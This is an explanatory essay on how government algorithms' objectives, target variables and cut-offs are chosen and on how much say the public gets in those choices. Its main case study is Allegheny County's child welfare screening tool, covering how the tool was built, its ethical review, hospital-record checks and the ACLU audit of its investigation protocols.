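# Public participation in choosing what government algorithms should optimize

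## What a government algorithm optimizes and who usually decides

Public agencies use algorithms to decide whose case gets attention first. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) scores families reported to the child welfare office. Amsterdam built a model called Smart Check to pick welfare applications for investigation, but later dropped it. Other systems rank patients waiting for a donated organ. Many of these systems are statistical models, which use patterns in past records to score each new case.

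Every government algorithm has an objective, which is whatever its builders set it to predict, maximize or balance. Choosing an objective takes both technical skill and a judgment about what matters and who should bear the consequences of mistakes. Public participation means people outside the agency and its suppliers have a say in that judgment. They may be the people the algorithm scores, their families, or the general public, and their influence can range from answering a survey to holding a veto.

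### From a public goal to a working model

A welfare office might receive 1,000 applications and want to pay the right people the right amount. Its staff cannot check every file, so the managers want to use a model to choose which ones to investigate.

The office's database has no column for "the right amount", so the office must choose a target variable, a recorded outcome that the model can learn to predict. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) describes this step as translating a policy goal into numbers, as when a lender who cares about creditworthiness predicts missed payments. The office's caseworkers tick a box whenever they discover an error in an application, and the office uses that tick as its target. The tick is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the office cares about, and it is incomplete because it exists only for files that somebody chose to check.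 If caseworkers checked applications from certain neighbourhoods more closely, the model will learn to predict more errors there. Testing may not expose the problem because, as Passi and Barocas (2019) point out in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, the test records usually have the same faulty labels as the training records.

Next the office decides which information about each applicant the model may use, such as income, household, past debts and address. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) note in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that one person can score above another with one set of inputs and below with a different set. Some of these decisions are openly moral. For example, US credit reports drop a bankruptcy after seven or ten years, whether or not it is still predictive. In welfare, it is hard to choose inputs that don't reflect poverty. Minutes of an ethics committee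 at France's family benefits agency, Cnaf (2025), describe it as inevitable that several variables reflect a household's finances, because many benefits depend on income. The only alternative the minutes mention is random selection, which would mean giving up the model. That choice may be too stark, because an agency could also drop some of the variables and accept weaker predictions.

A fairness criterion is a numerical rule for comparing how the model treats different groups. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 applicants are single parents, but they make up 45 of the 100 people the model flags. The office could require that single parents make up no more than 30 of the 100. Or it could require that, among applicants whose files are in order, single parents face the same risk of a needless investigation as everyone else. If errors in files are more common in one group, meeting one rule can mean breaking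 the other. Someone also has to decide that single parents are a group worth comparing.

The office needs weights when it has more than one goal. Suppose it wants to find many errors and also expensive ones, so it rates each application from 0 to 1 on the chance of an error and on the money at stake. Application A gets 0.5 and 0.1, and application B gets 0.3 and 0.6. If the chance of an error counts for 80% of the combined score, A ranks higher, with 0.42 to B's 0.36. If the two ratings count equally, B ranks higher, with 0.45 to A's 0.30.

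Agencies do not always say how much weight they give each aim. In April 2026, Cnaf (2026) said the model it had put into service that January was meant to correct errors, limit overpayments and identify people who were owed money. The agency's more detailed presentation, Cnaf (2026), describes a tool for targeting the files most at risk of high overpayments, which suggests that the agency puts most of the weight on limiting overpayments.

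Then comes the cut-off, the score at which a prediction leads to action. The office tries two.

| | High cut-off | Lower cut-off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications flagged | 100 | 250 | +150 |
| Needed checking | 60 | 100 | +40 |
| Investigated needlessly (false positives) | 40 | 150 | +110 |

The lower cut-off finds 40 more cases but also leads to 110 more needless investigations, or 2.75 for each extra case. An office should therefore lower the cut-off only if it thinks missing a case is more than 2.75 times as bad as investigating an innocent applicant. Statistics can't determine how much worse a missed case is. Mitchell and colleagues point out that the usual ways of scoring a model treat each mistake of a given kind as equally harmful, whoever suffers it. But an investigation that delays payment by a month is a nuisance to an applicant with savings, and may leave one without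 savings unable to pay the rent.

The last choice is whether to deploy the model. By this stage the office has spent money and time, and it can easily forget that it could instead check files at random or rewrite a confusing form. Fairness measures don't help with this choice. They describe how a model distributes an action across people but, as Mitchell and colleagues observe, don't assess whether any of the available actions is acceptable. In their example of pretrial detention, a court that only compares ways of choosing whom to jail may never consider sending text messages to remind people of their court dates.

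### Changing the target changes who gets flagged

Suppose the office now replaces the target "caseworker found an error" with "applicant was overpaid". One applicant wrote down the wrong date for a house move, which made no difference to the payment. Another filled in every line correctly but works irregular shifts, and the office paid too much because the wage data arrived late. A third left out a part-time job. The first and third applicants belong on the list under the old target, and the second and third under the new one. The model therefore learns to flag people with unsteady wages rather than people who struggle with forms. The office can't choose between the targets by comparing how often each model is right, because the 60 correct flags out of 100 were correct about errors, and a model that predicts overpayment has to be checked against overpayments.

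Research on US tax audits shows the same effect with real records. In *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity*, Black, Elzayn and colleagues (2022) used about 71,900 audits of randomly chosen taxpayers from 2010 to 2014 to simulate ways of selecting returns. A model that predicted whether a taxpayer had understated tax by more than $200 concentrated audits on people with lower and middle incomes. Predicting the amount instead shifted audits towards people with high incomes and raised the tax recovered from $3.6 billion to about $10 billion for the same number of audits. The share of audits that found nothing also rose, to 20–23%, and the audits cost more, since the most expensive income group can cost 41 times as much to audit as the cheapest. When the researchers ranked taxpayers by expected return on the cost of an audit, nearly all the audits were of people with low incomes.

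Which racial group an algorithm selects more often can also depend on its target. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others, although it does not record race. Much of the gap lies among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers. The IRS aims its main audit programme for this group at overclaimed credits. In simulations, that target selected Black claimants more often than other claimants, whereas a target of total underpaid tax selected them less often. The largest underpayments came from claimants who hid business income, who were disproportionately not Black. The simulations stand in for the real selection system, whose details are confidential and could not be published. The paper still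 attributes much of the disparity to a policy decision about which kind of underpayment to pursue.

### Who makes the choices

In practice, managers, data scientists and vendors usually settle these questions, and they may not see them as questions of value. Passi and Barocas offer the closest look at how this happens. One of them spent six months in 2017 working in the data science team of a large American company. One of its subsidiaries, which they call CarCorp, sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. A manager asked for better "lead quality". The business team decided that a good lead was one a dealer would finance, so the task became matching each person to the dealer most likely to approve them. But few dealers shared their decisions. The company had rough credit scores for about a tenth of its leads, and industry wisdom held that a score above 500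 made approval much more likely, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. The team looked for outside data but decided against buying any. Two months later, the company halted the project because the model could not tell people just above 500 from those just below.

Nobody set out to change the goal, and each step was a sensible response to missing data. But the two versions had very different consequences for borrowers. Almost everyone had some chance of reaching a dealer under the matching version, while people with credit scores below 500 might never reach one under the credit score version. Matching, however, would have copied whatever prejudices the dealers already had. Passi and Barocas decline to say which version was fairer, but they found that the staff never explicitly debated it. A public agency has statutes and elected superiors that CarCorp,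 a private firm, lacked, but it also works with whatever data it happens to hold.

An agency may have no part in these choices. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews with 19 employees in seven US cities, five of which had no capacity to build AI tools themselves. Vendors often refused to share basic information, such as accuracy for different demographic groups, and some called it proprietary. Cheap or free tools could bypass the purchasing process. One privacy specialist wanted somebody with the technical skill to say "what is acceptable here in terms of accuracy, error rates, thresholds". Such a person could tell the city that it faced 110 needless investigations for 40 more cases, but technical skill would not settle whether to accept them. The sample leans towards large cities, and smaller ones probably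 have even less bargaining power.

European work reports a similar pattern. *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions* (2024) cites earlier research in which discretion over public decisions moved from regulators to developers, and people without technical knowledge lost their part in important design decisions.

### Three reasons for asking the public

The argument from legitimacy is that people disagree about what an algorithm should optimize and no universal standard settles the dispute, so those with a stake in it should argue it out, even if they never agree. *Public(s)-in-the-Loop* (Shen, Cabrera and colleagues, 2020) discusses COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Officials may care most about its overall accuracy, and defendants about how often it wrongly labels someone dangerous. Voters already elect governments to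 settle such disputes, but elections can leave a group unheard for a long time, and benefit applicants are a small share of any electorate. In response to the claim that elections are enough, made in debates over American anti-poverty programmes, *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) quotes the example of Bedford-Stuyvesant, a New York district of 450,000 people that got its first congressman only in 1968, after a lawsuit.

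The people affected also know things that officials don't. Arnstein, who had advised the US housing department on participation, describes planners in Denver who saw that local shops overcharged poor residents and concluded that the residents needed consumer education. The residents explained that the same shops gave credit and were often the only place nearby to cash a welfare cheque. The two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. In the invented welfare office, applicants might explain that half the "errors" come from one badly worded question, which would be a reason to distrust the target variable. Arnstein also saw a limit to this argument. In repeated surveys, poor mothers said they most wanted small playgrounds, but most of them did not know what else was possible. She thought they might have ranked playgrounds lower if they had known that free health insurance was an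 option. Officials risk the same mistake if they ask people about a cut-off without telling them that the office could do without a model.

The third reason is to catch harm early, while changes are still easy to make. Several city employees whom Johnson and colleagues interviewed regretted a contract's terms only after the city had signed and harm had appeared. Cities often had to sign before they could try the system. Johnson and colleagues therefore join earlier calls for research on how affected people could dispute a system before an agency buys it. Some harms will appear only when the system is in use, so this is a reason to ask people more than once.

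Agencies can also invite public participation for self-serving reasons. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes the belief that including people is right in itself from the belief that it produces better results, and notes that "better" can mean more profit or more legitimacy for the designers. An agency that wants only the appearance of consent can get it by holding a well-attended meeting.

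### Arnstein's ladder

Arnstein wrote her article to tell such meetings apart from real influence. She defined citizen participation as citizen power and arranged it on a ladder of eight rungs:

- Manipulation and therapy, at the bottom, are participation in name only. Officials use an advisory committee to win support, or treat the participants as the problem.
- Informing, consultation and placation let people hear and be heard. Placation gives them seats on an advisory body, but officials keep the right to decide. Arnstein called all three tokenism when nothing further follows.
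- Partnership, delegated power and citizen control give people a share of the decision, then most of it, then full charge of a programme.

At the welfare office, informing would mean telling applicants by letter that a model exists and what its cut-off is. Consultation would mean running a survey on whether 40 more cases are worth 110 more needless investigations, then letting the managers decide as they see fit. Under partnership, the managers could not lower the cut-off without the agreement of a body that answers to benefit recipients.

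Arnstein's example of partnership is Philadelphia, where residents refused to endorse the city's application for federal renewal money until officials let them rewrite the section on participation. The residents won five of eleven seats on the policy committee, more than $20,000 a month for their own organizers and technicians, and a rule that no plan could go to the city council before the two sides had settled their differences. Only about fifteen of the first 75 cities in the programme shared significant power with residents, and all but one of those did so because angry residents forced them to. Arnstein admitted that the ladder simplifies, since real programmes might need 150 rungs, and both residents and officials disagree among themselves.

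By this measure, most participation in AI design ranks low. Delgado and colleagues examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let people comment on the user interface. Only eight let them influence the type of model, its input features, its objective or its decision thresholds, and none let them decide against using AI. This pattern means that people mostly get a say in how a system presents its results, after someone else has chosen what it predicts. Academic papers are an imperfect guide to what governments do, however, and Delgado and colleagues do not claim that every project should hand control to participants.

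Pandey and Saxena (2026), in *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, think better-run consultation will not solve this problem. They read 22 documents about three American systems, including the AFST, and argue that agencies record participation in forms they can count, such as attendance figures and coded comments. They say these records have room for a request to adjust a threshold but leave out a demand not to build the system. Because the study relies on documents, it is better evidence of how the official record treated people's objections than of what officials privately thought of them. Pandey and Saxena also object that technology designers now use Arnstein's ladder as a checklist, when she meant it as an argument about power.

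## Choosing what to predict about families in Allegheny County

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which covers Pittsburgh and its surroundings, received 15,768 reports of suspected child abuse or neglect in 2017, according to its *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate any report that alleges abuse or severe neglect. For the rest, which mostly concern less severe neglect, hotline staff decide whether to send an investigator, aided by a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST). At first the score could mean either that a child was likely to end up in foster care or that somebody was likely to call the hotline again. Since late 2018 it has predicted only foster care. Hotline staff and researchers brought about that change, and there is no record that families took part.

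### From a request for proposals to a hotline score

The department has kept a shared database of its clients since 1998, so hotline staff could look up a family's history of jail, drug treatment or earlier reports. But searching took time, and each screener decided alone how much that history mattered. In 2014 the department asked for proposals to make better use of the data across its services. It received 15 and chose a team led by Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology. The county and the team considered several uses, and in mid-2015 they settled on the hotline.

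Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues built the model from 76,964 records, each covering one child in one report made between April 2010 and April 2014 (*Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*, 2017). They traced what happened to each child over the next two years. They tested more than 800 facts about the child, the parents and other people in the report, and kept 112. The facts came from child welfare, jail, juvenile probation, welfare benefit and mental health records.

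The county argues for the tool on a web page titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. The county says that before the tool was introduced, staff closed 27% of the highest-risk cases without an investigation and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. The model itself sorted these cases into high and low risk, so the figures are persuasive only if its score measures risk well.

Hotline staff began using the AFST on 1 August 2016. The county puts the total cost at about $1.2 million, of which roughly a third paid for outside evaluations.

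### What the county asked the public

The department lists six meetings about the project. It held three early on to collect feedback from "key external stakeholders and funders". The other three were open community meetings. The department invited more than 30 groups to them, including the courts and the American Civil Liberties Union, to discuss the work so far, the timetable and the results. It also updated existing bodies, such as its advisory board on children and families. The department doesn't say how many of the invited groups came. It says the feedback influenced the project throughout, but it doesn't give an example.

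Hornby Zeller Associates, a consultancy the county hired to study the tool's launch, gives a fuller account in *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018). It describes the community meetings as presentations to advocacy groups, service providers, court staff and consumer groups. Presenters explained the tool's design, the research behind it and how hotline staff would use the score. Attendees asked whether the tool would collect new data about families, and the presenters answered that it used only data the county already held. The discussion also covered whether the tool would preserve or worsen racial and economic gaps.

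People who attended generally found the presentations encouraging and informative, though one needed several sessions to follow the subject. Another observed after the launch that the presentation had not changed in two years. This is thin evidence of public approval, because Hornby Zeller Associates interviewed a dozen people after the launch and at least half worked for the department. The others were service providers, advocates, funders and a family court judge. The consultancy does not mention interviewing any parent the county had investigated.

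The clearest sign of public discussion in the design is how the county decided whether to use race as an input. After the ethical review and long discussions among community stakeholders, staff and researchers, the county decided that the model could use race if doing so made it substantially more accurate. On a measure where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect, the model that predicted foster care scored 77% with race and 76% without. The county therefore left race out, while acknowledging that other inputs, such as criminal history, are correlated with it.

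Nobody appears to have asked these audiences what the model should predict. Vaithianathan and colleagues write that the research team and the county chose to predict long-term risk, and they mention no outside participant in that choice. Neither they nor Hornby Zeller Associates describe a meeting where officials asked whether to predict removals, repeat calls or something else, or whether to use a model at all. The published accounts cover the meetings in a few paragraphs, so someone in the audience may still have raised these questions. On Arnstein's ladder, the open meetings were informing, and the early ones may have reached consultation.

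Hotline staff had more influence than families. They told the researchers that the choice of which child in a household to record as the victim was somewhat arbitrary, so the model scores every child in a report. Later they asked the county to add the current allegation to the model's inputs. The county had left it out because the model was meant to predict long-term risk and screeners could weigh the allegation themselves. It agreed to the change because it made staff more confident in the score. The published accounts describe no comparable change made at a family's request.

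### The ethical review

Before the launch, the county also commissioned a review from Tim Dare, a philosopher at the University of Auckland, and Eileen Gambrill, a professor of child and family studies at the University of California, Berkeley. It published their analysis and its own response in *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (2017).

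In their review, Dare and Gambrill argued mainly that hotline staff, who were already making these decisions with errors and biases of their own, would do better with the tool. They judged the AFST ethically appropriate, subject to their recommendations, and added that failing to use the most accurate measure would also raise ethical problems. They preferred scoring families after a call to scoring every child at birth, because a call gives the county some reason to look. They recommended training for staff, limits on who could see a score, continued monitoring and enough money for services that work.

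They also addressed the concern that past racial bias would affect the scores. They wrote that a biased prediction in policing leads to more stops and searches, while a high AFST score leads to a visit in which a professional can find out what is happening and offer help. But many families will not experience an investigation as help, since it can end with a child in foster care. Vaithianathan and colleagues note that investigations can harm families and that the county should limit how many it conducts.

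The county agreed with the review and acted on much of it, giving staff three hours of training, restricting the score to hotline staff and hiring outside evaluators. The reviewers had also said that meaningful consent was difficult, perhaps impossible, to obtain for such a tool, and that the county's position depended on whether a diligent screener could already have found the same information. The county went further, replying that consent was not a relevant concern because staff could already see all the data.

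The review is a weak check on the choice of target. Dare and Gambrill base much of their case on the model's accuracy, but accuracy measures only how well a model predicts its chosen outcome, and they say little about whether foster care was the right outcome to choose. The accuracy figure also fell later, from about 77% to 70%, when the researchers realized that they had included some siblings in both the data for building the model and the data for testing it. Although the county calls Dare and Gambrill an independent team, Vaithianathan and colleagues list both of them as members of the consortium that won the contract.

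### Two targets, then one

Ideally, the researchers would have predicted the harm a child would suffer if the county did nothing. No records could show this, because the county had investigated about half the children in the data, and what happened to those children afterwards depended partly on what it did. Deaths and near-deaths from maltreatment were objective but too rare to model. Over about five years, only 21 children had died or nearly died from maltreatment more than 50 days after a call to the hotline. Official findings of abuse or neglect were another candidate, but they were not very meaningfully defined for the kind of report the AFST covers.

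The researchers therefore chose one outcome for each decision that hotline staff could make.

| Decision by hotline staff | Target variable | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | The child enters foster care within two years | 13% |
| Do not investigate | Somebody reports the child again within two years | 53% |

The reasoning was that staff should investigate families whose situation was serious enough to end in a removal, and leave alone families nobody would call about again. Separate models predicted removals and repeat calls, and staff saw only the highest score that any child in the report received from either model. Suppose an older child scored 12 for removal and 15 for a repeat call, and a younger child scored 7 and 11. The screener would see 15, and could not tell from the number whether it was for a removal or a repeat call.

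Version 2, which the county introduced in December 2018, predicts only foster care. Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues (2019), in *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, explain why the county dropped repeat calls:

- A high score could come from a custody dispute or another situation that produces frequent calls about the same issue, rather than from serious abuse or neglect.
- Black children are more over-represented in calls to the hotline than at any later stage, so a model that predicts calls will over-represent them too.
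- Hotline staff often did not think that the high-scoring reports needed an investigation.
- When the researchers compared scores with hospital records of injuries, the scores for repeat calls added nothing to the scores for foster care.

These are good reasons, but the county could have learned at least some of them without two years of operation. A parent who had been through a bitter custody dispute could have explained in 2015 why some families attract repeated calls.

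The change also weakened one of the county's defences. The county had argued that repeat calls were independent of the child welfare system because they come from the community. Without them, the AFST relies entirely on an outcome that the system helps to produce.

### Does the score predict harm or official decisions?

Officials decide when to remove a child from a family, so critics of the AFST argue that a model trained on removals may learn which families the system acts against rather than which children are in danger. The problem is worse for neglect than for violence, because neglect can include poor hygiene or inadequate housing, and officials may interpret poverty as neglect. The developers accept that the concern is valid. In their 2019 report, Vaithianathan and colleagues write that true rates of maltreatment are very difficult, if not impossible, to determine, so they have to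 use measures that the child protection system defines.

Evidence suggests that removals depend on more than danger to the child. Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, cite research from Michigan in which calls about Black children were 55% more likely to end in foster care than calls about White children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They estimate that before the AFST, staff in Allegheny County were 8.8 to 10.5 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a White child with the same potential for maltreatment. The AFST was trained on records from those years. Rittenhouse and colleagues, two of whom developed the AFST, also found that racial gaps in investigations and removals narrowed after its launch. That finding is evidence about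 the effect of giving staff the score, but it does not settle what the score measures.

#### The reply that judges order removals

The county answers that foster care is "reasonably independent" of its own agency, because a judge orders each placement and lawyers represent the parents, the children and the county. This helps prevent a child from being removed on a caseworker's word alone. Investigators also never see the score, so a high score cannot directly influence their decision to seek a removal.

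But a court hearing comes late in the process. Usually, somebody first has to report the family, hotline staff have to send an investigator, and the investigator has to conclude that the child is unsafe. Suppose investigators visit 100 children in each of two neighbourhoods, and 20 in each are in serious danger. They look harder in one neighbourhood and bring 16 cases to court, compared with 8 in the other. The judge orders a removal in all 24 cases and is right every time. The records still make one neighbourhood look twice as dangerous as the other, and a model trained on them will learn that difference.

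The developers' description of the target also weakens the county's reply. Their 2017 report treats a placement as a sign that child protection workers were worried enough to remove a child from the home.

#### The reply from hospital records

Hospital records are a better test, because doctors who treat an injury do not decide who enters foster care. For the first version of the AFST, the researchers matched 64,371 children named in reports with the records of the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh, where about a quarter of them had been treated. They then compared the children by the highest foster care score each had received.

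| Reason for hospital visit | Children who scored 20 | Children who scored 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-inflicted injury | 0.65% | 0.03% | about 21 |
| Physical assault | 3.14% | 0.18% | about 17 |
| Accidental fall | 5.25% | 3.79% | 1.4 |

The score rises steeply with assaults but only a little with falls, which would be hard to explain if it reflected only the habits of officials. However, this comparison included injuries from before a report as well as after it. An injury can lead to a report, which then becomes part of the history that raises later scores.

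When the researchers tested Version 2, they accounted for timing in one comparison by counting only hospital visits that came after a report. They calculated odds ratios for high-scoring children against all the others. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the groups, and for rare events a ratio of 2 means roughly twice the chance. They included cancer as a check, because abuse does not cause it and a score that detects abuse should not predict it.

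| Hospital visit after a report | All children | Black children | Other children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1.73 | 1.41 | 1.89 |
| Injury from abuse | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.60 |
| Suicide or self-harm | 1.71 | 1.30 | 2.23 |
| Cancer | 1.23 | 0.90 | 1.68 |

These links are much weaker than the earlier ones, partly because the comparison group now includes children with middling scores. The link with abuse is also weaker than the link with injuries in general, though one would expect the opposite if the score identified abuse.

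Vaithianathan and colleagues conclude from the cancer result that the AFST identifies children at risk of abuse-related injuries only. For all children together, the link between scores and cancer is too weak to distinguish from chance. But among children who are not Black, high scorers had clearly higher odds of a hospital visit for cancer, and the odds ratio is slightly higher than the one for abuse. High-scoring children in this group may have been more likely to use this hospital. The result may also be due to chance, since childhood cancer is rare.

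A later study had a more favourable result. *Hospital Injury Encounters of Children Identified by a Predictive Risk Model* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2020) compared the highest-scoring 5% of children with the lowest-scoring half. According to Contemporary Pediatrics' *Using maltreatment to predict hospitalization for injury rate*, the rate of abuse-related injury was 2.0 per 1,000 among the high scorers and 0.2 among the low scorers, and the study found no link between the scores and cancer. The tenfold difference is substantial, but the comparison leaves out the children in between, and these injuries were rare even among the high scorers.

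The score tracked injuries better for White children than for Black children. In its summary of the study, the developers' research centre, the Centre for Social Data Analytics, says this may mean the system is failing to protect some White children. It could also mean that removals of Black children are less closely related to the danger they face, in which case a model that predicts removals would be worse at predicting their injuries. Hospital records alone are not enough to decide between these explanations.

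They also miss much of what the AFST is for. Of the reports on which hotline staff have a choice, 29% allege inadequate physical care and only 9% allege physical maltreatment, according to figures from Rittenhouse and colleagues. A child who is hungry or lives in a dangerous house may never reach an emergency department. The hospital evidence is good reason to believe that the score contains some information about danger, but it doesn't show how much of the score comes from the system's past behaviour.

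### Disability and the Justice Department

The same question arises over families with disabilities. In January 2023, the Associated Press reported that civil rights lawyers at the US Justice Department had been scrutinizing the AFST (Ho and Burke, 2023, *An AI algorithm designed for child welfare could have the potential for discrimination*). The reporters relied on three unnamed sources and could not establish how far the department's interest went. A department spokesman declined to comment, and the county said it had not heard from the department.

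Several people had filed complaints the previous autumn. Robin Frank, a Pittsburgh lawyer, filed one on behalf of a father with an intellectual disability who was trying to get his daughter back from foster care. The AFST had at times used records of disability benefits and of diagnoses such as schizophrenia and mood disorders. The county said it had sometimes removed such data when it updated the model, but defended using it by saying that it helps predict the outcome.

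But the model predicts removal, so if officials are quicker to remove children from disabled parents, disability will predict removal whether or not those children are in more danger. The county also said it knew of no concerns about these inputs from earlier evaluations or community feedback. That is weak evidence that families accepted them, because the recorded discussions at its meetings were about privacy, race and economic disparities.

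### "Harm" on the county's website

The AFST was still in use in 2026. Rittenhouse and colleagues describe Version 3, from July 2019, as the most recent, and they define its target as a court-ordered removal within two years if the county investigates. In an April 2024 summary of research on the tool, the Department of Human Services similarly described the target as safety problems so serious that a judge will order a removal.

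The county describes the score differently to the public. In October 2026 its main page on the tool, also titled *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, described the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". Harm and removal overlap, but many children suffer harm that no official discovers, and a court that fears future harm may remove a child who has not been hurt. This description also omits the condition that the county investigates.

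Even people inside the department have found the difference confusing. After the launch, one employee told Hornby Zeller Associates that "risk" in the AFST meant a future report or a placement in foster care, whereas staff were used to it meaning an imminent danger of serious harm. The wording would also matter in any new consultation. Most parents would probably agree that the county should try to predict harm to children, but fewer might agree if asked whether it should predict which children a court will take away.

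## Setting the score at which a family is investigated

After Allegheny County chose to predict foster care placement, it still had to decide how likely a child's removal must be before it sends an investigator. County leaders set this cut-off for the AFST and have revised the rules around it twice. The published accounts do not mention any resident taking part.

### The costs behind a cut-off

Suppose a hotline's probabilities are calibrated, so that of 100 families given a 20% chance of needing an investigation, about 20 need one. Let p be the probability for one family. Let C_FP measure how bad a needless investigation (a false positive) is, and let C_FN measure how bad it is to miss a family that needed one (a false negative).

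If the hotline investigates, it risks a needless visit, with an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. If it does nothing, it risks a missed case, with an expected cost of p × C_FN. Investigating is at least as good as doing nothing when p × C_FN is at least (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If a missed case counts four times as much as a needless investigation, the cut-off is 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2. Of five families who each have a 0.2 probability of needing an investigation, on average one needs it and four do not. Investigating all five would then mean four needless investigations, and investigating none would mean one missed case, which counts just as much.

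The formula also works in reverse, giving the ratio implied by a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, 0.1 that a missed case is nine times as bad, and 0.05 that it is nineteen times as bad. An agency that picks a cut-off without discussing how bad each mistake is has still picked a ratio. If it has too few investigators to use a lower cut-off, the ratio depends on how many investigators it decided to pay for.

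### From a probability to a protocol

The AFST turns a probability into a recommendation in four steps:

1. The model estimates each child's probability of a court-ordered removal within two years.
2. The software converts each probability into a score from 1 to 20. Each score covers five percent of the children's records in the data that the developers used to test the model. A 20 means that the probability would have been in the top five percent of those records, which date from 2010 to 2014.
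3. The software takes the highest score of any child in the household.
4. A rule that the county calls a protocol combines that score with the children's ages.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) gives these rules:

| Protocol | Condition | Default |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk | Highest score is 18 or more, and at least one child is under 16 | Investigate |
| Low-risk | Highest score is 12 or less, and every child is at least 7 | Do not investigate |
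| None | Any other combination | Staff see the score and decide |

Under the first two protocols, hotline staff see a label instead of a number. Supervisors can override both defaults, but it is easier to add an investigation than to drop one. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, a supervisor who closes a high-risk report must justify it in writing, whereas staff can investigate a low-risk family without a supervisor's approval.

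Taking the highest score in the household also makes large families more likely to reach the threshold. Fifteen percent of children's records have scores of 18 to 20. If three siblings had unrelated scores, the chance that at least one reached 18 would be 1 − 0.85³, or 39%. Siblings share parents and much of their recorded history, so the real effect is smaller. Even so, Vaithianathan and colleagues reported that 24% of all reports fell under the high-risk protocol in Version 2.

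Researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, a non-profit organization of statisticians, audited the tool with data that the county gave them. The ACLU's *The Devil is in the Details* imagines a family with children aged 5, 10 and 15, whose scores are 5, 10 and 18. Somebody has called the hotline about the youngest, who has the score of 5. The county could have designed the screen in several ways:

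| What staff could see | Result for this family |
|---|---|
| Every child's score | 5, 10 and 18 |
| The score of the child named in the report | 5 |
| The highest score | 18 |
| The county's protocol | High-risk, investigate by default |

All four follow from the same predictions. If the county used only the named child's score, staff would decide for themselves whether to investigate this family. No protocol would apply, because the low-risk one can't be used when there is a child under 7. Under the actual rule, staff investigate the report about the five-year-old by default because of the teenager's score.

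The county has a reason to look beyond the named child, since its staff must assess every child in a home. A parent might still want to know that an older child's history can decide whether the family is investigated. Staff also can't tell from the high-risk label which child raised the score.

### Which households cross the line

The auditors applied the current protocols to the records from 2010 to 2014 and found that 33% of Black households would have been labeled high-risk, compared with 20% of other households. They counted a household as Black if the county's data recorded at least one person in the report as Black. Black households also scored higher on average than other households with the same number of children, so household size did not explain the gap.

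Much of this disparity appears only when the software combines children's scores into one result for the household. When the auditors scored each child separately, similar percentages of Black and non-Black families received each score, except at 1 and 20. The gap at the top of the scale widened when they used the highest score in each household. The developers had mostly tested the model's accuracy on individual children, although staff see one result for the whole household. When the ACLU researchers tested it on households instead, the tool sometimes had lower accuracy and more false positives.

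The choice of inputs can also move a family over the threshold. The auditors found people whose records differed only in whether the alleged abuser had a history of behavioural health treatment. That history added between zero and three points, so it could raise a score from 15 to 18. When the auditors rebuilt the model without juvenile probation records, its accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 73.7%, but the share of families with such records that it labelled high-risk fell by more than 10%.

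These figures show what the rules would have recommended for old reports, and the county investigates many families against the recommendation. The gap of 33% to 20% also does not prove that the tool treats Black families unfairly, because the audit could not measure how much danger the children were in. But according to the AP, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University found that in its first years of use, the tool also flagged a disproportionate number of Black children for "mandatory" investigation, the county's earlier name for the default.

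### Do staff follow the default?

Staff often overrode the default. Between December 2016 and November 2018, they investigated 61% of reports labelled mandatory, 47% labelled high, 42% labelled medium and 31% labelled low, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services.

The 61% is a poor measure of the label's influence, because staff would have investigated many of these families anyway. Before the launch, the developers calculated that staff were already investigating 75% of the reports that the tool would label mandatory. The 75% comes from earlier years, when the county investigated a larger share of all reports, so the comparison does not prove that the label backfired. The department concluded that its defaults had led to "only minimal additional concurrence" with the model.

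One reason it gave was that many of the children in these reports were older, and the allegations did not feel like abuse or neglect to hotline staff. The model gave these children high scores because their families had long histories with child protection and other services. Citing the hospital data, the department considered pressing staff harder to follow the protocols. It also considered directing these teenagers to other support. Staff and managers may therefore have agreed that a teenager needed help but disagreed about whether an investigation would provide it.

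Without a default, a score may change very little. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, studied a similar tool in Douglas County, Colorado. They analysed transcripts of 41 meetings in which caseworkers discussed 207 reports. In meetings where the tool was available, the teams made an initial decision, looked at the score and then made a final one.

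The caseworkers welcomed scores that matched their own view and explained away those that did not, usually by arguing that the tool relied too much on a family's past or had no information about the current situation. They mostly ignored scores in the middle. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." A high score changed the final decision in only two cases, both times from closing the report to investigating it.

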